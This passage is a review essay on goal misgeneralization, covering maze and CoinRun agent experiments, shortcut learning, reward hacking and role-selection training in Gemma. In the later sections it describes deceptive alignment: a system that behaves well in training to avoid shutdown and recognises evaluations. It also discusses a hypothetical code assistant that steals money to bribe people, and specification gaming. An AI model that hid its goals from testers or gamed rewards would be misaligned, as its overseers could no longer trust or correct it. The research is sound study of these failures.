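In the first maze, the mouse had to choose between an object and a place. Langosco and colleagues built a second maze in which the agent had to choose between two visual cues, much like the cue-conflict images used to test networks. They trained it to reach a yellow diagonal line at a random position, then replaced the line with a yellow gem, which matched its colour, and a red line, which matched its shape.

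The agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to cross the red line to reach it. In the 2021 version of the experiment, the researchers trained an agent on a yellow gem and then offered it a yellow star and a red gem. That agent also chose by colour, preferring the yellow star.

In training, the agent earned points only for an object that was both yellow and a line. When it later chose a yellow object that was not a line, Langosco and colleagues therefore call this goal misgeneralization only if the designer wanted lines.

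### What the agent could see

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents to examine this result and found that much of it has an explanation other than colour being easier for agents to learn than shape.

The agent often couldn't see the red line. The game draws its pictures at 512 by 512 pixels but shrinks them to 64 by 64 before the agent receives them. In a sample of 100 levels, the line vanished about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. If an agent goes to the gem because it is the only object on the screen, we learn little about colour and shape.

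Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore built a simpler version, with a 5-by-5 maze, no dead ends, and objects that stayed visible. This cut training time from about 40 hours to 40 minutes, so they could train 100 agents that differed only in the random seed. Trained agents needed about four steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random. Most still preferred the yellow gem to the red line, but several had no preference.

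When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents switched to the line. A general preference for colour over shape can't explain this, because green is no more yellow than red is. The explanation has to do with how computers store colour. A picture reaches the agent as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and yellow is simply red and green together. An agent can learn to find a yellow line by using only the red grid or only the green one, and nothing in training favours either. On a black background, the choice determines what it can see later:

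| Grid the agent uses | Red line | Green line | Yellow gem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | visible | invisible | visible |
| Green | invisible | visible | visible |

If an agent that uses the green grid is offered a red line and a yellow gem, it can see only the gem, so it appears to choose by colour when it is really taking the only object it sees. If the line is green, the same agent sees both objects and may well take the one with the familiar shape.

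To test this, the researchers trained 100 more agents on black backgrounds, then offered each a red line and a green line to reveal which grid it used. About as many agents preferred red as green. These preferences accounted for 56% of the variation in how the agents later chose between a red line and a yellow gem (R² = 0.56).

That is strong support, but it leaves much unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it had apparently learned something about shape as well. The researchers also trained 100 agents on a red line, which appears in only one grid on a black background, and expected no misgeneralization. But the agents split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they can't explain why.

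A few random seeds also produced very unusual agents, which is another case of underspecification. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

### Agents with consistent preferences

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, examined how an agent's choices depend on everything it has been trained on. Their mazes were 8 by 8 squares and contained objects in three colours (red, blue and black) and four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). They trained 12 agents to reach one object each, then trained copies of each agent on a second object, which gave 108 agents. They also trained agents in mazes with a distractor (a useless second object), which brought the total to 298.

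They then tested each agent on every pair from a set of 24 objects, some of which had a new colour or shape. That makes 276 test environments, with 100 runs in each.

The agents might have behaved erratically, since they had no training on such choices. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score, as in chess ratings, so that the difference between two scores predicts how often an agent picks one over the other. This works only if the preferences are consistent, because no scores can fit an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Scores based on three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the favourite in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

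Shape usually mattered more than colour. For example, an agent trained on a red cross mainly pursued crosses. But there were exceptions, such as an agent trained on a red diamond that mainly pursued red things. Crosses had the strongest effect and black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest.

Agents also kept valuing features of earlier goals. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still valued blue things and diamonds, although neither was rewarded in the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent learned less about the new feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Brown and Young compare this to gradient starvation, since red already predicted the reward and left little to learn from the cross.

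### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young developed a model, called latent policy gradients, that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history without looking inside the network. It replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with a list w of ten numbers. A list φ records which colour and shape an object has, and a matrix S, the same for all agents, describes how strongly each feature affects learning. The value of an object, and the probability that the agent goes to it when nothing else is available, are:

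v = φ · Sw

P = e^v / (1 + e^v)

The model then simulates training by changing w in small steps to increase the sum of P for the training goal and a small bonus for staying undecided. The bonus, which has weight c, stops the goal's value from growing forever. Without distractors, the steps end when that value reaches 1/c. A second training stage starts from the w that the first stage produced and changes it only as far as the new goal requires, so w keeps much of what the first stage put there.

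Training on one object also raises the value of similar ones. If all values start at zero, the value of another object after training on goal g is:

v(other) = (1/c) × similarity(other, g) / similarity(g, g)

The matrix S determines the similarities. With the figures that Brown and Young obtained from their data (including c = 0.698), the formula gives these values for a choice between shape and colour:

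| Trained on | Same shape, new colour | Same colour, new shape |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross | Blue cross: 0.90 | Red ring: 0.35 |
| Red diamond | Blue diamond: 0.60 | Red ring: 0.68 |

On this model, the first agent should follow shape and the second should slightly favour colour, and the real agents did so. If the model is right, agents have no general preference for shape or colour, and which one they follow depends on the particular shape and colour.

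Brown and Young measured their prediction error by KL divergence, which is zero if the predicted probabilities exactly match the observed ones. The model has 57 adjustable numbers for all 298 agents.

| Prediction | Error |
|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 |
| Same, ignoring the order of the training stages | 0.153 |
| Same, using only the last training stage | 0.204 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 |
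| Separate feature values fitted to each agent's own choices | 0.125 |

The last row shows the lowest error possible for any model that adds a value for colour to a value for shape, so the full model does well. It also predicted agents with two training stages fairly well (an error of 0.185) when the researchers had fitted it only to agents with one. It predicted the preferred object correctly in 87.7% of cases, or 79.0% excluding runs in which the agent reached neither object.

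Comparing the first three rows shows that the earlier goal matters a good deal, while the order of the two goals matters very little for the overall fit. Brown and Young did find clear order effects when two goals shared a feature, so they suspect their model doesn't yet capture these effects properly.

### Why did colour win in one maze and shape in the other?

The size of the objects partly explains why agents preferred the yellow gem in the original experiment. In its largest mazes, an object was only one to four coloured pixels, which leaves hardly any shape to recognise. Brown and Young drew each object in a square of 16 by 16 pixels. But size can't be the whole explanation, because most agents also preferred the yellow gem in the simplified maze, where the shapes were clearly visible.

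The choice of colours probably matters more. A yellow line stands out on black in two of the grids. A yellow gem appears in both of these, but a red line appears in only one, so the test favoured the gem. Brown and Young used red, blue and green, each of which appears in only one grid, so neither object had this advantage.

The maze may even have favoured shape over colour. Agents could find black objects in it, so the floor must have been lighter than black. On a white or grey floor, a red cross and a blue cross look like the same dark cross in the green grid, so an agent that used this grid would treat them alike. This is only a guess, but repeating the experiment with floors of different colours would test it.

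The networks differed as well, and Brown and Young trained each of their agents with a single random seed. Given how much the seed affected Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results, the preferences of any one agent in the 2026 study may be partly due to chance, though the averages over many agents are more reliable. Studies of image classifiers don't settle the question either, since Brown and Young's result agrees with Ritter and colleagues' but not with Scimeca and colleagues'.

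### A definition that doesn't need rewards

Shah and colleagues wanted a definition of goal misgeneralization that would apply to any learning system, including one without a reward. They define a capability as a task that a model can do after a little tuning, such as a better prompt or brief extra training. A goal is a task that the model's behaviour accomplishes without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs if, in a new setting, the model has the capabilities needed for the intended goal, but its behaviour fits some other goal.

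Langosco and colleagues' definition omits the requirement that the model could still achieve the intended goal. That requirement excludes a mouse that goes to the corner because it can no longer reach the cheese. Shah and colleagues admit that "a little tuning" is vague and call their definition of capability provisional.

Each example must meet three criteria. The model must behave well in training but badly in the new setting, it must visibly keep its skills there, and it must now perform some non-trivial task almost perfectly.

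In one example, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know. During training, it often had a partner that visited them in the correct order, so it learned to follow the partner. Shah and colleagues then replaced this partner with one that always chose a wrong order. The agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles and did far worse than an agent moving at random. Its input included the penalty it received for each wrong sphere, so it had the information it needed to stop. This case is more informative than most because nobody designed the agent to fail this way. The researchers built many of their other examples to produce the failure, and they note that such examples are little evidence of how common it is.

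In the other example, which involves no reinforcement learning, the researchers gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt with ten worked problems. In each, a computer evaluated an expression with two unknown variables, such as x + y − 3, and asked the user for both values before answering. Gopher did well on new problems with one or three unknowns. But when the problem was 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" and gave the answer only after the user replied, even though the prompt told it to answer once all the values were known.

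Shah and colleagues describe Gopher's goal as asking at least one question before answering. This fits their definition of a goal, which only describes what a system reliably does. The behavior is weaker evidence that Gopher was aiming at anything, because a model that had just copied the pattern of the ten examples, each with a question before the answer, would behave the same way.

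## Is goal misgeneralization shortcut learning in an agent?

Goal misgeneralization mostly fits the 2020 definition of a shortcut. The CoinRun agent follows a rule that works on new levels similar to its training levels but fails when the coin is in a different place, even though the intended rule would still work. But calling this "goal misgeneralization" also implies that the agent keeps its skills and uses them to achieve something else. That claim is hard to apply to an image classifier, and much of the argument that goal misgeneralization is dangerous depends on it.

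### Citations and people

Langosco and colleagues cite the shortcut paper in their survey of related work, as evidence that networks may rely on shortcuts. They cite it once more when they give two reasons why a proxy may be easier to learn than the intended goal. The first reason, for which they cite the paper, is that a network's inductive biases may favour the proxy's features. The second is that an agent may come across a proxy more often than it earns a reward, as with the keys and chests. This second reason has no close counterpart in image classification, where the network gets a correct label for every training picture.

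The goal misgeneralization paper also has a personal link through its Tübingen-based author, Lee Sharkey, whose work the German Research Foundation supported. Sharkey suggested the set of games the researchers used and came up with the CoinRun demonstration. This doesn't show that the Tübingen vision groups took part, and none of the shortcut paper's authors is listed as an author or acknowledged in the goal misgeneralization paper. The researchers credit the organisers of the AI Safety Camp with bringing them together, and thank Rohin Shah and Evan Hubinger for their guidance.

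Shah and colleagues don't cite the shortcut paper, but they cite two of the studies it draws on, the one on pneumonia in X-rays and one on a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow.

The idea of goal misgeneralization arose separately in AI safety, where informal discussions go back at least to 2016. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues gave it a detailed theory in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They considered networks that run their own search, comparing possible plans by how well each serves some objective. Training selects such a network because its outputs score well, so its internal objective may differ from the one it was trained on. Hubinger and colleagues call making these two objectives match "inner alignment", and choosing a training objective that matches what the programmers want "outer alignment".

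In Hubinger and colleagues' main example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. They then imagine a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, where the agent might go to either. This is a cue-conflict test, though they don't call it that. They also connected the problem to ordinary machine learning a year before the shortcut paper appeared. They call it "closely analogous" to the failures of other models to generalise, because many rules fit the training data and the programmers had only one of them in mind.

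### One problem, two vocabularies

An example from Shah and colleagues shows how little separates a wrong rule from a wrong goal. A program learns to book flights for Alice by finding weights that predict her past choices. It gives each flight a score and books the one with the highest:

score = w₁ × cost + w₂ × stops + w₃ × night

Here "night" is 1 for a night flight and 0 for a day flight. Alice likes cheap flights, dislikes flying at night and strongly dislikes stops, so her own weights are −1, −5 and −3. But the weights 1, −5 and 2 also predict what she chose:

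| Flight | Score with Alice's weights | Score with the learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen: cost 7, no stops, night | −10 | 9 |
| Rejected: cost 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| Rejected: cost 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |

Now suppose that Alice can take a non-stop flight by day for 4 or by night for 7. Her own weights give the flights scores of −4 and −10, so she would take the day flight. The learned weights give them scores of 4 and 9, so the program books the more expensive night flight.

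Like the classifier that weighed a cat's fur against its outline, the program that books Alice's flight adds up weighted features, and in both cases several sets of weights fit the training data equally well. We can say the program has learned the wrong rule, and because it books the flight instead of only predicting which one Alice would take, we can also say it has learned the wrong goal.

Shah and colleagues describe misgeneralization broadly enough to cover both. As with underspecification, several rules can fit the training data equally well. Inductive bias and chance determine which one the model learns, and developers can only find out which it is by testing out of distribution.

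The remedy is also the same. Placing some coins at random breaks the link between the coin and the end of the level, just as Stylized-ImageNet breaks the link between texture and class. But someone has to know which link to break. Shah and colleagues point out that researchers often fail to include the right variety in training data even for image classification, and that doing so is harder for a system that acts in the world. For example, an assistant trained before 2020 to arrange Alice's social life might have learned to book restaurants, because nothing in its training distinguished that goal from booking wherever Alice prefers to meet. The two goals would differ in a pandemic. Too many such conditions stay constant during training for anyone to vary them all.

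### What agents add

Langosco and colleagues think that capabilities can be separated from goals in reinforcement learning. Roughly, an agent's capability is what it has learned about how the environment works, and its goal is what it has learned about the reward. In CoinRun, one can watch the agent jump over obstacles on its way to the wrong place. A classifier only gives an answer, so when the answer is wrong, there is usually no other behaviour to show whether the network has lost a skill or applied it to something else.

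The agent that followed its partner around the coloured spheres shows the difference, because Shah and colleagues made it fail in a second way. It got stuck when they turned its view upside down. The agent scored far below zero when it followed a misleading partner, whereas an agent that does nothing or moves at random usually scores 0 or 1 in this game.

Langosco and colleagues generalise from this kind of case, arguing that a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states, while an incapable one can only cause accidents. This understates the harm of accidents, which can be fatal in a hospital or a car. The comparison is more convincing as a claim about what happens as systems improve.

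Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) make that claim in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, using a simple kind of planner as their example. One part of the planner predicts what each action will lead to, and another estimates how much reward the result will bring. Better predictions normally make such a system more reliable, but if the reward estimates are wrong, better predictions help it carry out the wrong plan. Suppose a planner overvalues red objects, and its owner loses a point each time it touches one. If it reaches a red object in half of the mazes, its owner loses half a point per maze on average, and the loss rises to a full point per maze if it learns to reach one every time.

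An agent can also cause the change that exposes its mistake. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it. It could also pick up shields, which earned no reward but destroyed any monster that ran into the agent. Training games lasted 25 steps, with monsters present for nearly all of them, so picking up shields was almost always sensible. When the researchers lengthened the game to 200 steps and changed nothing else, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on games of 100 steps, which included periods without monsters, didn't make this mistake.

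In another of their games, an agent earned rewards by chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly the fewer were left. As it got better at chopping, it cleared nearly the whole forest, then went a long time with almost no reward before it learned to leave some trees standing. Unlike an image classifier, the agent changed its own environment by acting. It also never stopped learning, so there was no separate test. The 2020 definition of a shortcut, which relies on i.i.d. and o.o.d. tests, would need some adjustment to fit such a case.

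The most worrying difference, still largely hypothetical, is that an agent could behave well in training to hide its real goal. Shah and colleagues imagine two highly capable systems that behave identically throughout training. One does the task as intended, while the other pursues something else and behaves well because it knows its developers would otherwise shut it down. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment. The cue-conflict images revealed texture bias because ResNet-50 can't recognise a test and change its answers to suit the testers. A system that could do this might pass every out-of-distribution test it recognised. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) points to extensive evidence that leading language models can already tell artificial evaluations from real use. Such deception would require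 this ability, among others, but a model can have it without having a hidden goal.

### Flawed rewards and correct ones

Geirhos and colleagues count reward hacking as a form of shortcut learning, citing a program that paused Tetris to avoid losing. Later researchers separate reward hacking from goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues distinguish the objective the designers want, the one they build into the training, and the one the system's behaviour reveals. Reward hacking, which they call specification gaming, comes from a mismatch between the first two, while goal misgeneralization comes from a mismatch between the last two.

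Langosco and colleagues suggest a practical way to tell the two failures apart by scoring the bad behaviour with the original reward. The Tetris program scores well because its reward was flawed, whereas the CoinRun agent scores badly when it runs past the coin, because its reward was right but the agent learned something else from it.

The later distinction is better, and the 2020 paper's own definition of a shortcut supports it, because pausing Tetris fails even when the test is unchanged. It fails by the designers' standards in the game the program was trained on, though it may never fail as measured by the reward. The remedies also differ, because more varied games wouldn't fix a reward that favours pausing, and a better reward wouldn't help an agent that has only seen the coin at the end of the level.

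It can be hard to tell goal misgeneralization from faulty feedback. InstructGPT is a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, it gave detailed advice. Shah and colleagues suggest that it had seen few harmful questions in training, so "give an informative answer" fitted the feedback as well as the intended goal did. That would be goal misgeneralization. But raters were instructed during training to put helpfulness first. If they would have preferred the detailed advice, the feedback was at fault. One of the model's developers guessed that the ratings of such answers were probably quite noisy, and Shah and colleagues leave the question open.

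Images raise a further difficulty because ImageNet has labels only for its own photographs, whereas CoinRun's reward is code that can score any level, wherever the coin is. A cat with elephant skin has no label until someone decides what to call it, so one can't score ResNet-50's answer with the original feedback in the way that Langosco and colleagues suggest.

### Is the cat with elephant skin a case?

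Researchers disagree about whether shortcut learning in classifiers counts as goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues write that misleading correlations in image classification can be viewed that way. In their list of examples, a network meant to detect skin tumours has the goal of detecting rulers, and the pneumonia network has the goal of detecting the hospital. Barzdukas and colleagues instead treat shortcut learning as a failure of capability, and contrast it with capable behaviour that developers didn't intend.

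The pneumonia example fits poorly with one of the criteria that Shah and colleagues set for their own experiments, which is that the system must perform some non-trivial task almost perfectly in the new setting. Detecting the hospital can't have been the network's whole task, because it had also learned something about pneumonia.

Shah and colleagues don't discuss texture bias, so the following application of their three criteria to it isn't theirs.

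Goal misgeneralization requires good behaviour in training and bad behaviour in the new setting. ResNet-50 does well on ordinary photographs, but whether "elephant" is a bad answer for the merged picture depends on what the designers wanted. If they wanted the network to name the shape, as people do, texture bias meets this criterion.

They also require that the system visibly keep its skills. ResNet-50 did so on the single picture of the cat, where it clearly still recognised the elephant skin. The evidence is mixed over the whole set of cue-conflict images. Hermann and colleagues found that about 40% of ResNet-50's answers matched neither the shape nor the texture, which looks like a loss of skill.

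The formal definition also requires the system to be capable of the intended task after a little tuning. Networks of this kind probably are, at least in part, since Mummadi and colleagues doubled how often a network answered by shape without changing any of its filters.

The remaining criterion is that the system performs some other task near-perfectly. The obvious candidate here is naming the texture, which ResNet-50 did for only 48.4% of the pictures. That is far above chance but far from perfect, and ResNet-50 named the texture much less consistently than the CoinRun agent moved right.

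On a strict reading, texture bias isn't goal misgeneralization, because ResNet-50 doesn't classify by texture consistently enough. A looser reading is possible, since Shah and colleagues describe the shield-collecting agent's goal as somewhere between the intended goal and the fully mistaken one. ResNet-50 might similarly use a mixture of texture and shape. But the more we allow mixtures to count as goals, the less it adds to say that a classifier has a "goal" rather than a "decision rule".

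### Morgan's Canon and talk of goals

Having a goal sounds like the kind of high-level ability that, under Morgan's Canon, we should be slow to credit to a machine. A rule such as "press right, and jump when something is in the way" would explain much of what the CoinRun agent does without assuming that it is trying to reach a particular place.

The strength of this objection depends on what one means by a goal. Shah and colleagues use the word only to describe what a system's behaviour achieves, and they say explicitly that the system needs no inner representation of the goal and no desire to pursue it. In this sense, an agent that always presses right can have the goal of reaching the end of the level, and saying so does not violate the canon.

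Hubinger and colleagues use a much stricter criterion. For them, a system optimises for something only if the system itself searches through possible actions or plans, and one can't establish this from behaviour alone. A bottle cap doesn't meet the criterion, because it keeps water in a bottle only as a result of a person's search for a shape that would work. They write that image classifiers in general don't do this kind of search either.

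Ngo and colleagues take a position in between. They say that a system plans towards an internally represented goal if it consistently chooses behaviours by predicting whether they will lead to certain outcomes. The system needn't have a separate component that stores the goal.

Goal misgeneralization is easy to demonstrate with the weak sense of "goal", but the argument about danger depends on a stronger one. An agent with only a reflex to press right can't find a new way to the end of the level if the usual one is blocked, and it can't deceive anyone. The agent in the tale of the two systems has to predict what its developers will do and plan around it. So evidence that CoinRun agents have goals in Shah and colleagues' sense is not yet evidence for the kind of goal that would make a more advanced system dangerous.

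### Does this reach advanced systems?

Ngo and colleagues call it an open question how far existing networks plan towards internal goals when nobody has built planning into them. They cite a study in which networks trained only to make good decisions showed signs of planning and could handle harder problems than those in their training. They expect planning to become more common because it uses limited data efficiently and developers will want systems that can work on long tasks.

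They then argue that such systems might learn the wrong goals in three ways, one of which is the misleading correlation familiar from image classifiers. For example, many tasks require acquiring resources, so training on a wide range of tasks could reinforce acquiring resources as a goal. Some hope that a very capable system would understand what its developers want and therefore want it too. They reply that training, not the system, determines its goals, and that training selects for low error and for whatever the inductive biases favour. This argument essentially applies the shortcut account to goals.

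Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that goals misgeneralize but denies that this supports predictions of catastrophe. A system that put slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to worry about it. The catastrophic argument requires agents so indifferent to everything else that they would disempower humanity to get what they want. Most people want money but don't rob banks, because they have other values too. According to Thorstad, no existing example of goal misgeneralization comes close to the degree this argument requires, and many involve very simple systems.

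Thorstad also expects the problem to shrink as systems train on more varied data, and points out that any current language model can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake. When asked, GPT-4o called it an inefficient strategy. This is weak evidence, because GPT-4o was an old model by 2026 and a correct explanation in a conversation doesn't show what a system would do after training that rewarded hoarding keys. The agent among the coloured spheres still followed its partner even though its input included the penalties it received.

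But Thorstad is right about where the burden of proof lies, and researchers who study the problem have conceded much of his point. Shah and colleagues describe a programming assistant that learns the goal of getting people to accept its code, and eventually steals billions of dollars to bribe them. They call this story "quite implausible" and say only that they know of no technical reason that rules out such a catastrophe. Hubinger and colleagues describe their own work as speculative.

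The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes the evidence as mixed and experts as divided on how likely AI systems are to actively undermine human control in the next several years.

One recent experiment does involve language models. Barzdukas and colleagues first taught a small model, Gemma 3 1B, to respond to multiple-choice questions in either of two roles. Each question was labelled "A" or "B". As "Alice", the model answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and as "Bob" it did the opposite. After this training, it took each role about half the time.

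The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning on questions labelled A only, rewarding correct answers. The model became Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on questions labelled B. The questions were the same apart from the label, so the model can't have lost the knowledge it needed. Training on B instead had the reverse effect, and the general pattern also appeared in a model with 27 billion parameters.

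A simple calculation shows why. In the researchers' mathematical model, role i has weight wᵢ (how often the model takes it) and earns an average reward rᵢ in training. Each weight depends on an adjustable number ηᵢ, and a larger ηᵢ means a larger weight. Training changes it at the rate:

dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ (rᵢ − average reward over all roles)

Suppose Alice always answers correctly on A, so her reward is 1, while Bob always refuses and gets 0. With equal weights, the average is 0.5, and the rates are 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for Alice and −0.25 for Bob. Alice's behaviour on questions labelled B doesn't affect the calculation, so training on A would favour her just as much whether she answered all of them correctly or gave harmful answers to every one.

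This counts against the idea that a system's knowledge protects it from misgeneralizing. It doesn't show how common the problem is, because the researchers deliberately put both roles into the model, and they don't expect natural failures to look much like this one. Most of the game experiments have the same limitation. Shah and colleagues propose a more informative study, which would take many features that stay fixed in training, vary each one afterwards, and count how often a system turns out to have the wrong goal. Repeating this with larger systems would test Thorstad's expectation that the problem shrinks.
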